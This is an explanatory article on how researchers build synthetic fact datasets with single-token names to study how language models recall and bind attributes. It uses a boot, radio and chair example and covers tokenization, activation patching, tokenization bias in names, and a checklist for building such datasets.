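# Synthetic fact datasets with single-token names for studying how language models recall attributes

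## What are these datasets, and what kinds of recall do they test?

A synthetic fact dataset is a collection of short texts about small invented worlds. Researchers generate the texts by filling the blanks in fixed sentences with words from short lists, then ask a language model questions about them. This is part of interpretability, the study of how the internal workings of an AI model produce its output. The aim is to learn how a model recalls an attribute of a person or thing, such as the country that makes a boot. In a dataset with single-token names, the model reads every name as one unit, so each name occupies exactly one position in the input.

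Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026), in *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, built a set of this kind. One of its worlds has three products, four relations and twelve countries:

| Relation | boot | radio | chair |
|---|---|---|---|
| manufactured in | Mexico | Japan | Sweden |
| designed in | Jordan | Brazil | Argentina |
| exported to | Turkey | France | Australia |
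| banned in | India | Canada | Spain |

The same template turns the columns for the boot, the radio and the chair into sentences. The boot's sentence begins "The boot is manufactured in Mexico and designed in Jordan", then gives Turkey as the export market and India as the country with the ban.

To question the model, Dai and colleagues show it one worked pair and leave a second for it to complete. For this table, the question would pair the boot with Jordan and ask what goes with the radio. The answer is Brazil. If the question asked outright where the radio's design comes from, a model could get some way by matching the phrase "designed in" against the earlier text and copying what follows. General knowledge doesn't help, since the radio does not exist. Because each country appears only once, a wrong answer can show whether the model mixed up the product or the relation. France belongs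 to the right product but the wrong relation, and Argentina to the right relation but the wrong product.

### How a model processes the example

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a token as a word or part of a word, often with a space attached. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens. It mostly keeps common English words whole and splits other words into parts. Jurafsky and Martin's example tokenizer splits the German word *Trägheit* into three tokens. Each family of models has its own tokenizer, so a word that is one token for one model may be two for another.

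A language model produces a multi-token answer one token at a time. When asked who wrote *The Origin of Species*, it first gives a high probability to "Charles". Once "Charles" is part of the input, "Darwin" becomes the likely next token. An answer like "Brazil" takes only one step if the tokenizer encodes it as a single token.

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that gives each input token its own position and carries a vector, a long list of numbers, from that position up through a stack of layers. The stack can have from 12 to 96 or more layers, according to Jurafsky and Martin's 2025 draft of the transformer chapter. Dai and colleagues studied the products and countries in two models, Llama3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, and Qwen3-8B, which has 36. Both use vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector at one position and one layer is called an activation.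 The single word "Mexico" therefore has 32 activations in the Llama model, one per layer, and a researcher can read or replace any of them.

Two components change the vector at each layer, and both do so by addition:

$$h_i^{\ell} = h_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $h_i^{\ell}$ is the activation at position $i$ after layer $\ell$, $a_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the attention component, and $m_i^{\ell}$ is the output of the feed-forward component, usually called the MLP (multilayer perceptron). Interpretability researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, they can ask how much each component contributed to the final answer.

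Attention moves information between positions, and no other component does. An attention layer contains several units, or heads, that work in parallel. In simplified form, one head computes

$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of the activation at position $j$ and the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ add up to one. A large weight means that position $i$ takes in a lot from position $j$. The condition $j \le i$ matters a great deal for these datasets, because it means that information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In the boot's sentence, the activation at "Mexico" can take in something from "boot" and "manufactured". The activation at "boot" can hold nothing about Mexico, which has not yet appeared. Any internal record that the two belong together must sit at "Mexico" or later, and for that reason Dai and colleagues look for it at the attribute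 tokens.

The MLP is a small two-layer network that transforms the vector at each position separately, using the same weights at every position in a layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, gives the usual view that attention routes and combines information across positions, while MLPs often transform features and retrieve factual knowledge. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that in Qwen-based models, factual recall is concentrated more in attention than in the MLPs. The idea that MLP layers store facts came from work on GPT models, and it may not apply to every transformer.

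The model multiplies the top-layer activation at the last position of the input by a matrix to get a logit, or score, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. So attention has to bring whatever the model has recorded about the radio and Brazil to that last position before the model can answer.

### Recall from the prompt and recall from the weights

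Dai and colleagues write a fact as a triple $(e, r, a)$ of an entity, a relation and an attribute, as in (radio, designed in, Brazil). Other authors write "subject" for the entity, and some write "answer" for the attribute. This notation assumes that a relation gives each entity one attribute. That is easy to guarantee in an invented world, but real facts don't always fit. For example, "Paris" and "France" are both correct continuations of "The Eiffel Tower is in".

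A model can recall an attribute from the prompt or from its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights stay the same for every input, while activations are recomputed each time. In recall from the prompt, the input states the fact. For example, the text includes "The radio is designed in Brazil", and the model must later produce "Brazil". In recall from the weights, the model must supply a fact that the input leaves out. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) uses the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", where the answer, Italy, can come only from training.

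Feng and Steinhardt (2023) make the same distinction in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* A pairing that exists only in the prompt has to be held in the activations, because the weights contain nothing about it. They call the task of keeping such pairings apart the binding problem. It arises only when the prompt has at least two entities of the same kind. With one product and one country, a model could answer correctly by repeating the only country in the prompt.

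Recall from the prompt still depends on the weights, which do all the computing, including interpreting the word "designed". The distinction is only about whether the link between this entity and this attribute comes from the prompt or from the weights.

Some questions require information from both the prompt and the model's weights. In Feng and Steinhardt's main example, Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob lives in the capital city of Thailand. When asked which city Alice lives in, the model must answer "Paris", which isn't in the prompt. The link from Alice to France comes from the prompt, and the link from France to Paris comes from the weights. Either link can fail on its own. Answering "Bangkok" would suggest that the model attached the wrong country to Alice, while "Marseille" would suggest that it had the right country but the wrong capital.

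*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, 2026) studies a different mixture. Its introductory example pairs Albert Einstein with Germany and Isaac Newton with England, then leaves Marie Curie for the model to complete. The pairs are evidence of which relation is meant, but the model needs stored knowledge both to recognise that the relation is nationality and to complete Curie's pair, because the prompt contains no fact about her. The question about the boot and the radio has the same format, with a worked pair or two followed by an incomplete one, but its facts are in the prompt. Without the three sentences about the products, the question about the radio has no answer.

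### Three ways to set up the facts

Researchers have three main designs to choose from, and each gives them control over something different.

The boot, radio and chair are an example of invented facts in the prompt. The researcher takes an existing language model and writes new facts for each input, choosing how many entities there are, which attribute goes with which entity, and the order and wording of the facts. The researcher can then delete a fact, swap two countries or move the radio ahead of the boot, and see what changes. The model still has associations from its training, and "Sweden" may well fit "chair" better than "radio". But if the pairing is random, these associations don't systematically favour the right answer over the wrong ones.

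Because researchers can choose the names freely, they can also test a finding on names that were not used to obtain it. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses prompts with two entity-attribute pairs and a query. In one experiment, the researchers used half of the entities to estimate the internal signal that marks an entity as belonging to the first or second pair, then tested the signal on the other half. If a signal works on names it was not estimated from, it is unlikely to be a quirk of particular words. This design cannot show how a model stores what it learned in training, because the facts being tested were not in the training data.

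Researchers can use real facts that the model already knows. They select these facts rather than invent them, and much of the work is discarding unsuitable ones. Chughtai and colleagues ended up with 106 hand-written prompts covering 10 relations. They kept a fact only if the correct attribute was among the model's ten highest-scoring next tokens, and it usually came first. They also wanted the subject and relation to determine a single tokenized answer, which counted against attributes with synonyms, such as "football" and "soccer". In most cases, the attribute's first token had to be enough to identify the whole attribute. Subject names had no such requirement, so "Kobe Bryant" and "The Eiffel Tower" were both acceptable.

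The researchers also avoided answers that the model could copy from the question, such as the city of the Sydney Opera House. That rule seems to have had exceptions, because the Opera House appears among the example subjects for that relation. Within these limits, the researchers could hold the relation fixed and vary the subject. The reverse was harder because models tend to recall few facts about any one subject. For example, they associate Michael Jordan strongly with basketball and much more weakly with everything else. The researchers also couldn't control how often a fact appeared in the training data, or in what contexts. The advantage of the design is that it tests knowledge a language model learned from ordinary text.

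The remaining design is to invent the facts and train a model on them, which lets researchers control the learning itself. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) train a transformer on 256 subjects with eight attributes each, or 2,048 facts. Every subject and attribute is a single token because the researchers define the vocabulary. By default, they place 80 filler tokens between the subject and the attribute, generated by a random process that differs for each type of attribute. The filler serves the same purpose as an English phrase like "is in the country of". The researchers set the number of subjects and how easily the types of filler can be told apart. They can also hold some subjects back from a later stage of training to test whether a new skill extends to them.

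Researchers can also choose where in the network to store the facts. For their theoretical analysis, Huang and colleagues construct an MLP that stores every triple instead of training the model to learn them, then freeze it and train only part of the attention component. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) also places MLPs with known contents inside transformers, and checks whether the network takes its answers from the MLP or has memorised the facts in its attention weights. Researchers cannot check this as cleanly in a commercial model. However, these experimental models are less realistic. The transformer that Vasudeva and colleagues train has only two layers with one attention head each, and its training data contains no English sentences. A mechanism found in it may explain what larger models do, but researchers still have to check whether those models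 use it.

It is hard to tell from the phrase "factual recall" which of these designs a paper uses. Chughtai and colleagues use it for retrieving real facts stored in a language model. Vasudeva and colleagues use it for recalling invented facts from a small network, but only when the wording signals which attribute is wanted. When the model must infer this from example pairs, they call the task "contextual recall". Huang and colleagues call a very similar task "in-context factual recall", which suggests that the model reads the facts from the prompt, although they come from its weights. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* has its own "Synthetic Sequential Factual Recall" task. Feng and Steinhardt, who study facts stated in the prompt, call their subject binding and reserve "factual recall" for facts stored in the weights.

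## Why use only names and words that are a single token?

Dai and colleagues draw their entities and attributes from lists of single-token names and other concepts. This rules out most of the world's names and many countries. Researchers accept this because words that span several tokens complicate almost every step of an experiment.

Dai and colleagues search for the record of a binding by taking one vector per attribute, usually from layer 15. A one-token attribute such as "Mexico" has only one vector at that layer, so the researcher knows which to use. If a tokenizer splits "Liechtenstein" into four tokens, layer 15 has four vectors for the country. The researcher must then pick one, average them or use them all, and at the early tokens the model has not yet read the whole name. This choice can greatly affect the results. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how language models handle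 drug names, measured the effect of replacing activations at different tokens of a name. On one task, the peak effect in the model Meditron3 was about fifty times larger at the last token than at the first.

Single-token words also keep prompts the same length. This matters for activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy an activation from one run into the other. If they change "Mexico" to "Japan" in the boot's sentence, every later word stays at the same position. If they use a country whose name is three tokens long, the later words shift by two positions, and an activation copied to the same position number goes to the wrong word. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) discusses sentences with two people's names, in which the model has to supply the right name at the end. By changing the names but keeping their positions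 fixed, researchers can use patching to locate where the model processes them.

Researchers who need longer words have to discard data or approximate. *What's in a Name?* swaps real drug names for made-up ones and keeps a set of four prompts only if the names all have the same number of tokens and so do the full prompts. This filter and another for the size of the effect left 168 sets. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares prompts whose time spans and reward amounts take different numbers of tokens. It aligns the prompts at their section markers and interpolates between them, so a token a quarter of the way through a section in one prompt is matched with the token a quarter of the way through that section in the other. The matched tokens come from the same region of each prompt but may not belong to corresponding words.

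A one-token answer also needs only one prediction. To measure which pronoun a model expects, Dunefsky and Cohan (2024) subtract the logit of " he" from the logit of " she". For the question about the radio, a researcher can compare "Brazil" with "Argentina" in the same way. The probability of an answer $a$ with $n$ tokens is instead a product over $n$ steps:

$$P(a) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} P(t_k \mid \text{prompt}, t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

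The probability of a multi-token answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the later factors may have little to do with recalling the fact. For example, "Lanka" is very likely after "Sri" whatever the question was. Longer answers also tend to score lower, because each extra factor is at most one.

Each single-token word has its own entry in the vocabulary, so the model's score for one answer can't be confused with its score for another. When answers span several tokens and a researcher looks only at the first, two answers may be impossible to tell apart. For example, if South Korea and South Africa are both candidates, a high score for "South" supports both.

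### Checking a word against a tokenizer

In *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, Elhelo and Geva (2024) checked pairs of words such as Chile and Santiago by putting a space in front of each word and running the tokenizer of the model they were studying. They discarded the pair if either word came out as more than one token. Nayeem and Rafiei (2026), in *Who Gets a Token, and What Does It Carry?*, also required that the token decode back to exactly the original text.

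A word in the middle of a sentence usually has a space before it, and many tokenizers attach that space to the word. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has separate tokens for "water" with and without a leading space. Some words are a single token only with the space, so Elhelo and Geva added it to keep as many words as possible.

The space matters for answers too. If a prompt ends with a colon, the natural next token is " Brazil", with a leading space. If the researcher accidentally types a space after the colon, the model has to continue with "Brazil", which is a different token that some tokenizers may not have.

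Even a word that passes the check can have several one-token forms. Elhelo and Geva list 13 tokens for "water" in Llama-3.1's vocabulary, including capitalised forms and the German "Wasser", but only five in GPT-2's. A model can spread probability over these forms, so a researcher who scores only one may underestimate the answer's probability. To allow for this, Elhelo and Geva counted a match for most relations if the right word was among the top 25 tokens for Llama-3.1, or the top 10 for models with smaller vocabularies.

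Because tokenizers differ, researchers have to rebuild the list of single-token names and words for each model. An and Rudinger (2023) note in *Nichelle and Nancy* that "Nancy" is one token for BERT, while GPT-2 and RoBERTa split it into "N" and "ancy". Elhelo and Geva started with the same country-capital pairs for every model, but could use 45 for Llama-3.1 and only 32 for Pythia. A larger vocabulary doesn't always help. They could use their list of consecutive years, such as 1728 and 1729, for Pythia and GPT-2 but not for Llama-3.1, whose vocabulary is more than twice as large.

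### The rule in early fact tests

The single-token rule predates most of the experiments on binding. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) introduced LAMA, a test of the facts stored in a model's weights. Several of the models it tested predicted the next word, but the best results came from BERT, a masked model that learns to fill in blanks using the text on both sides. LAMA turned each fact into a sentence with a blank, such as "Adolphe Adam died in ____", and checked how highly the model ranked the right word.

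A masked language model fills each blank with one token. LAMA therefore kept only facts with single-token answers, and dropped two of the five relations in one of its sources because most of their answers were longer. The paper explained that generating longer answers involves extra settings, such as how many alternatives to keep during the search and how to correct for length, which would obscure the knowledge the test was meant to measure. LAMA also restricted every model to about 21,000 tokens common to all their vocabularies, since a larger vocabulary makes it harder for the right token to rank first.

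Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues (2020) objected in *X-FACTR* that using only single-token answers biases the test. Multi-token entities such as "United States" appear in more than 75% of the facts in Wikidata, the database they used. They built a test in 23 languages that included such entities. With the simplest way of generating answers in English, a multilingual version of BERT got 22.4% of the single-token answers right but only 5.6% of the longer ones. A score based on single-token answers alone would have greatly overstated the model's knowledge of the full set of facts.

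Their results also support LAMA's original worry. The model had to choose how many blanks to fill, and giving it the right number raised accuracy by 75% on average across languages. With the same weights, a more elaborate search roughly doubled accuracy on longer English answers, to 11.1%, but cut accuracy on single-token answers to 9.3%. For the language Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in, the model's one-token answer was "Spanish", but the elaborate search returned "his own words". So although the single-token test was biased, the test with longer answers partly measured the search procedure.

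Later work added practical objections. *Evaluating Language Models for Knowledge Base Completion* (2023) keeps answers such as "Ball Aerospace & Technologies" because someone filling gaps in a database doesn't know in advance which missing answers are long. If a model cannot produce long answers, that is a real limitation. *Common Sense Beyond English* (2021) points out that multi-token concepts are very common in many other languages, and gives the Chinese word for "library", 图书馆, as an example.

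These objections matter less for invented facts. LAMA and X-FACTR estimate how much a model knows, so leaving out hard facts distorts their estimates. The invented world of the boot and the radio has no true facts to leave out. However, a mechanism found with short, common words may not be the one a model uses for other words.

Most current models generate text from left to right, so researchers don't have to guess how many blanks an answer needs. This makes longer answers easier to score than they were for BERT, but it doesn't align the positions in two prompts.

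### What the rule leaves out

Nayeem and Rafiei measured how restrictive the single-token rule is for first names. They ran 497,583 names, mostly from Florida voter records, through the tokenizers of 12 language models. Only 23,095 names, under 5%, were a single token for at least one model, and 4,052 were a single token for all 12. The count for individual models ranged from 4,998 for DeepSeek to 20,020 for Aya.

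Single-token names are mostly short and common. In a statistical model of 7,469 fairly frequent names, an increase of one standard deviation in log frequency nearly tripled the odds that at least one tokenizer encoded a name as a single token. An increase of one standard deviation in length halved the odds. So a single-token list favours names that a model has probably seen often in training and may already associate with particular people or places.

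The rule also favours some groups of people. Among the same 7,469 names, 64.8% of those associated with non-Hispanic White men were a single token in at least one tokenizer, compared with 12.1% of those associated with non-Hispanic Black women. Frequency and length explain only part of this gap. With both held constant, the odds of being a single token were 3.36 times as high for names associated with men as for names associated with women. Compared with names associated with White people, the odds were 0.42 times as high for names associated with Black people but 1.55 times as high for names associated with Asian people and Pacific Islanders.

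An and Rudinger had found a similar imbalance in 5,748 names, and they asked whether the number of tokens affects a model's behaviour. They put names into multiple-choice questions about social situations, where the name should make no difference. For each name, they recorded how often the model chose a wrong answer containing a given word, such as "violent". They then tested whether these frequencies alone could predict which of two groups a name belonged to. An accuracy of about 50% would mean that the model treated the groups alike.

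For BERT, the accuracy was close to 100% in nearly all comparisons, including those between groups that differed only in race or only in number of tokens. The results for RoBERTa and GPT-2 were similar but weaker. The choice between single-token names and longer names therefore affects more than convenience, even if both lists have the same demographic make-up.

Nayeem and Rafiei found related differences in newer models. They paired single-token names with names of two or three tokens from the same demographic group, matched for frequency and length. They gave the model identical evidence about each person, such as a fellowship applicant, and measured which adjectives an intermediate layer favoured. The adjectives differed systematically between the two kinds of names in all eight groups. They don't conclude that tokenization caused the difference, because they could not observe how often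 each name appeared in the training data.

In an experiment on binding, names are mostly labels, so these biases are unlikely to create a false finding if the pairings are random. They matter more when researchers compare how models treat different people, or assume that a result for "Emily" holds for "Emilee", which a tokenizer may split into "Emi" and "lee". Researchers can balance their lists, though this still leaves out names that no tokenizer keeps whole. Nayeem and Rafiei found 25 matched pairs of names for each of eight groups, with one name in each pair a single token for Qwen, Llama and Ministral models.

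### Designs that allow longer words

The easiest way to include longer answers is to identify each by its first token, as Chughtai and colleagues did for most of their real facts. In *The Canonical Order Problem*, Schrader, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used this method to study how models produce lists, such as all the Formula 1 world champions. At each layer, they checked how highly the model ranked the first token of every item, both with and without a leading space, and took the higher rank.

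For this part of the study, they mainly chose items with different first tokens, but they acknowledge that some drivers' names may share one. The list of German states has the same problem, since Saxony and Saxony-Anhalt begin with the same word.

Schrader and colleagues found that some champions ranked highly while the model was producing the list but never appeared in it. They take this as a sign that models can miss items that played a part in the computation. If a missing driver shares a first token with another champion, though, the high rank could belong to either. The three missing drivers they plot may well not have this problem, but a researcher would need to check each name to be sure.

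Another option is to allow several tokens but control where names and answers differ. In *Latent Taxonomies*, Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about invented things to see whether a property learned for one thing would spread to related ones. They wanted names with no prior associations, so they used a program that generates pronounceable non-words, such as "bisder" and "ruper". Tokenizers usually split made-up words, and these names took two or three tokens each. Sobotka and colleagues made sure that no two names shared a last token, and read the activation at that token, the first position where the model has seen the whole name.

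They controlled the answers more tightly. Each property consists of an invented verb and adverb, as in "gruffres branely" or "crambles peedly". Comparing whole phrases was unreliable, so they supplied the same verb in both cases and compared only the adverbs. The two adverbs had the same number of tokens, so neither could score higher merely by being shorter, and they already differed at the first scored token.

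Even invented words can carry associations. One generated name, "cokol", is close to *sokol*, the Czech word for falcon. Some names made the model's next-token predictions much less certain, and results varied between runs with different vocabularies. Supplying the verb also helped with this unexpected problem.

This design suits researchers who need unfamiliar names, which are rarely a single token. For patching, they would still have to pair names with the same number of tokens, because swapping a two-token name for a three-token one shifts every token after it and breaks the alignment between prompts.

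The remaining possibility is to score whole answers, which works better with a fixed list of candidates than with open-ended generation. *Multilingual LAMA* (2021) found that the original LAMA method ranked the right multi-token answer first 3% of the time on average, compared with 17% when the model chose only among answers of the right type, such as countries. In an invented world, the researcher already has such a list.

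Length can still distort the comparison, and correcting for it is not straightforward. When Jiang and colleagues divided each answer's log-probability score by its number of tokens, overall accuracy in English fell from 13.7% to 8.6%. Researchers who invent their own facts can avoid needing a correction by choosing candidates with the same number of tokens, as Sobotka and colleagues did with their adverbs.

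## How is such a dataset built?

The boot, the radio and the chair come from a set of 5,000 short stories, 1,000 for each of five domains. To make a story, Dai and colleagues draw words at random from short lists, arrange them in a table and use a template to turn the table into sentences. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then rewrites the sentences as a story. Because a program chose the facts, the researchers know the right answer to every question about them.

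### The closed-world method

Dai and colleagues adapted this procedure from *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes* (Feng, Russell and Steinhardt, 2024). Feng and colleagues wanted to recover from a model's activations every fact stated in a text. To score their results, they needed texts whose facts they could list in full, so they wrote about a closed world with a fixed set of relations and a fixed list of possible values for each. Everyone in it has one of 60 first names, lives in one of 16 countries, has one of 14 occupations and likes one of 41 foods.

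Each text describes two people who have no attribute in common, so it states exactly six facts, such as LivesIn(Carol, Italy). A method is correct if it outputs exactly those six. This scoring wouldn't work for a newspaper article, because readers would disagree about which implied facts to count.

The values in a closed world don't have to be single tokens. Every food on the list takes two tokens in the Llama 2 tokenizer, and Feng and colleagues found that the second token carried the information about the food. They filled their template 512 times to train their probes and another 512 times to tune them. They then used GPT-3.5-turbo to rewrite the texts as one-paragraph stories and translate the stories into Spanish, so they could test whether probes trained on template sentences would also work on freer text.

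In this world, each attribute fits only one relation. "Italy" can only be where someone lives, and "cleaner" can only be someone's job. Feng and colleagues use this when they match names with attributes and infer the relation from the attribute's list. Dai and colleagues took all four of an entity's attributes from the same list, so that the attribute no longer reveals the relation. Mexico could be the country that makes, designs, imports or bans the boot, so the model has to keep track of the relation as well as the product.

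### Five domains and their word lists

Each text has three entities with four attributes each. The domains differ in their relations and in the lists that supply the words:

| Domain | Entities | Relations | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| country | 3 of 51 objects | manufactured in, designed in, exported to, banned in | 12 of 23 countries |
| city | 3 of 47 names | born in, lives in, loves, dislikes | 12 of 20 cities |
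| relation | 3 of 47 names | spouse, child, teacher, boss | 12 names from the same list |
| job | 3 of 47 names | current, dream, previous and disliked job | 12 of 16 jobs |
| object | 3 of 47 names | created, bought, sold, favourite | 12 of 51 objects |

The "relation" domain covers relationships between people, such as Eric's marriage to Tara. Its entities and attributes come from the same list, so "Brad" can be a parent in one text and a child in another.

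Short lists can still produce a huge number of worlds. In the country domain, there are 51 choices for the first product, 50 for the second and 49 for the third. The twelve countries fill twelve different slots, so their order counts too:

$$51 \cdot 50 \cdot 49 \times \frac{23!}{11!} \approx 124{,}950 \times 6.5 \times 10^{14} \approx 8 \times 10^{19}$$

There are so many possible worlds that 1,000 random draws will almost certainly all be different, so a probe that does well on new stories can't have done so by memorising whole worlds.

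However, the figure greatly overstates how varied the texts are. Only 51 × 4 × 23 = 4,692 individual facts about a product and a country are possible. A thousand stories state 12,000 facts, so each possible fact appears between two and three times on average. A new story is a new combination of facts, most of which have appeared in other stories.

The job domain has less variety still. It has about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> possible worlds, but every text uses 12 of the same 16 jobs. Any two texts therefore share at least eight jobs, and each job appears in three-quarters of the texts. Findings from this domain cover only those 16 words, however many stories the researchers generate.

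The short lists also make it hard to test a finding on new words. The obvious way is to split each list in two, fit a probe on texts made from one half and test it on texts made from the other. Since a text needs 12 different attributes, the list must have at least 24 words. Only the name and object lists are long enough. The country list has 23 words, and the city and job lists have fewer.

Feng and colleagues didn't have this problem, because each of their texts uses only two countries. They split both names and countries into training and test words when they looked for the part of the activations that carries binding. Dai and colleagues did test their method on different words in one experiment, where they compared it with Feng and colleagues' method. They fitted their own method on texts with one set of entities and tested it on 400 texts with another.

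### One world in three forms

The first form of the world that includes the boot is a plain-text table with a header row and one row per product. Dai and colleagues used such tables as model input in some experiments, since a model can process a table like any other text. The second form is the template sentences, which differ only in the product and its countries.

GPT-4o-mini's version opens in "a bustling market", where the boot attracts attention, the radio is "sleek" and the chair "stylish". It ends with a remark about the complexities of global regulation. In between, all twelve facts appear in their original order, but the wording varies.

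Each attribute also gets a label made of two numbers. One gives the entity's place in the order in which the text introduces the entities, and the other does the same for the relation. Mexico is [1, 1] because it belongs to the first product through the first relation. The labels stay the same when the wording changes:

| Label | Country | Template wording | Story wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | Mexico | manufactured in | manufactured in |
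| [1, 2] | Jordan | designed in | designed in |
| [1, 3] | Turkey | exported to | made its way to |
| [1, 4] | India | banned in | faced a ban in |
| [2, 1] | Japan | manufactured in | manufactured in |
| [2, 2] | Brazil | designed in | designed in |
| [2, 3] | France | exported to | shipped to |
| [2, 4] | Canada | banned in | couldn't be sold in |
| [3, 1] | Sweden | manufactured in | crafted in |
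| [3, 2] | Argentina | designed in | designed in |
| [3, 3] | Australia | exported to | found its way to |
| [3, 4] | Spain | banned in | banned in |

The rewriting step changed half of the twelve phrases, which makes it harder for a model or a probe to rely on repeated wording. Dai and colleagues added the step for this reason, but it also complicates labeling. Countries always appear at the same position in the template sentences, but their positions vary in the stories, so a program has to search each story for "Mexico" and attach the label to the position where it finds the word.

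This labelling needs no human annotators and gives 12,000 labelled attributes per domain. If the draws are random, the words don't correlate with the labels. "Chef" should appear about 62 times under each of the twelve labels in the job domain, so a probe can't predict the label by recognising the word. Dai and colleagues could therefore treat their success in reading both numbers from the activations as evidence about binding.

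### What the numbers could be standing in for

The labels depend on the order of the text. If the story of the boot had begun with the radio, Japan would be [1, 1]. The draws are random, so any product can come first and the entity number isn't tied to a particular product.

Each relation has a fixed number. In the country texts the paper prints, manufacture is always relation 1 and the ban is always relation 4. In the basic design, relation 1 also comes first for every product, so a probe that predicts 1 for Mexico might be detecting that the country came first in its group, that it is linked to manufacturing, or both.

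Dai and colleagues made several variants to separate the numbers from the order of the words. In one, they kept the first entity's attributes in order, which fixes the relation numbers, and shuffled the attributes of the other two entities. In another, the text leaves an entity and returns to it later. For example, one story gives the country of manufacture for a window, a glass and a keyboard before returning to the window's design. They also wrote 13 patterns that leave out some of the facts, with 1,000 stories each. In the sixth pattern, the first person has only a birthplace and a current city, the second has a loved and a disliked city, and the third has a birthplace and a disliked city.

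These variants weaken the link between relation number and word order, but manufacture is still relation 1 in the country texts. A researcher could remove this fixed pairing too by starting some texts with the ban and others with the export market, and renumbering the relations each time.

### Flaws in the words and sentences

Some of the words have more than one meaning. Georgia is both a country and an American state, and Jordan is on Dai and colleagues' list of countries and Feng and colleagues' list of first names. Among the cities, Austin is also a first name, and Split (in Croatia) and Perm (in Russia) are also ordinary English words. The city list also includes Kansas, which is normally the name of a state, but "Kansas City" would have broken the single-token rule.

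When the pairings are random, these ambiguities probably matter as little as the biases in names, unless a researcher wants to compare words, for instance to find out why a model recalls Jordan less reliably than Sweden.

A badly chosen word can also make a question impossible to answer. In the prompts of *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026), ten people each fill a different container with a different liquid, and the question asks who filled one of the containers. The list of containers includes "cup", "mug" and "jar", but also the word "container" itself. When a prompt uses that word, "Who filled the container?" could refer to any of the ten people. The researchers kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, which may have removed some of these cases.

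Some template sentences in Dai and colleagues' dataset are ungrammatical. In the city domain, Brad "loves London and dislike Detroit". In the job domain, Luke dreams of becoming "a actor" and dislikes being "a artist", because the template always has "a" before the job. GPT-4o-mini corrected these errors in the stories. Correcting the article would create a problem in datasets whose questions end with it, because "an" would let the model rule out every job that starts with a consonant. Dai and colleagues' questions have no article before the answer, so they don't have this problem.

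The relation domain may have a less obvious flaw. The paper prints the spouse, child, teacher and boss of four people. The spouses are Tara, Ava, Kim and another Tara, while the other twelve names are like Jack, Paul and Fred. A random shuffle of the sixteen names would put all four spouses' names in the spouse column only once in 1,820 tries. Dai and colleagues may have matched spouses by gender to make the sentences more natural. If they did so throughout, a probe could often recognise a spouse from the name alone, without any information about binding. The other four domains show no such pattern.

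The rewriting adds details of its own. In one story, Brad's child Jack becomes his son, and Gary's child Joe becomes a boy. In a story from the object domain, Jay becomes "an artist who created a stamp", although the table does not give him a job. This is harmless in the object domain, where the questions are about objects, but in the job domain an extra "artist" could give Jay a fifth job that has no label, or repeat a job that belongs to someone else.

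Feng and colleagues had a similar problem. In their example, Carol lives in Italy and likes apples, but GPT-3.5-turbo described her in a countryside full of apple trees before mentioning which fruit she likes, so a probe for foods may respond to the trees.

As a comparison for their probes, they asked the model about every person in each text and allowed only answers from the right list. The model got all six facts right for every template text, but for 93% of the stories and 40% of the Spanish translations. It may have misread some of the rewritten texts, some may no longer have stated all the facts, or both.

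### A checklist

A researcher who builds a new set can avoid most of these problems with a few precautions:

- Use different words for all the answers in a text, and draw new words for each text. *Legible Failures* (2026) pairs eight nouns with eight action words in every trial. The nouns come from a list of 47 and the action words from a separate list of 25, and the researchers redraw both each time, so the noun in the question gives no clue to its partner. Repeating an entity can be useful if the answers still differ. Feng and Steinhardt wrote prompts in which Carol from Italy likes arts and Carol from Japan likes hunting, while two people called Samuel, also from Italy and Japan, have other hobbies. Neither the name nor the country is enough to find the hobby, so the model has to combine them.

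- Balance the order of the facts. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt tested whether a model could tell which of two workers was male and which was female. In half of the texts, they swapped the two sentences that state the genders, so a method that relied on sentence order would fail. Feng and Steinhardt also wrote a version of their main task that names both people before both countries and links them with "respectively". In the original version, each person shares a sentence with the right country and no other, so a model could rely on sentence boundaries. It is also worth counting how often each type of text occurs. *CondRelBench* (2026), a test of whether models understand relations that hold only under certain conditions, has 3,000 synthetic texts, with exactly 600 for each of five types of condition.

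- Keep some words and templates for testing only. Splitting the finished texts at random isn't enough. *Bucketing the Good Apples* uses 80% of its prompts for training and 20% for testing, but each prompt contains half of the words on every list, so almost every word will appear on both sides of the split. The lists have to be long enough to divide, or the texts short enough to need fewer words. A new template tests something else, namely whether the finding depends on a particular sentence. Training on template sentences and testing on stories does this, but if the result gets worse, the researcher also has to find out whether the stories still contain the facts.

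- Check every rewritten text. A program can confirm that each attribute appears exactly once and that no other word from the list has slipped in. It should also run the model's tokenizer on the finished story, because a rewriter may turn "Mexico" into "Mexican" or put a word in quotation marks, and the result may no longer be the single token that the researcher checked. Checking the facts is harder. A program can find "France" in the story of the radio, but it can't tell whether "shipped to" still means "exported to". The researcher can have a second model answer all twelve questions from the story alone, discard the stories where it fails and read a sample of the rest. A stricter option is to have people do the rewriting, as four linguists did for *CondRelBench*, though this takes far more work than sending 5,000 texts to GPT-4o-mini.

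## How is recall measured at one position, and what does each measurement prove?

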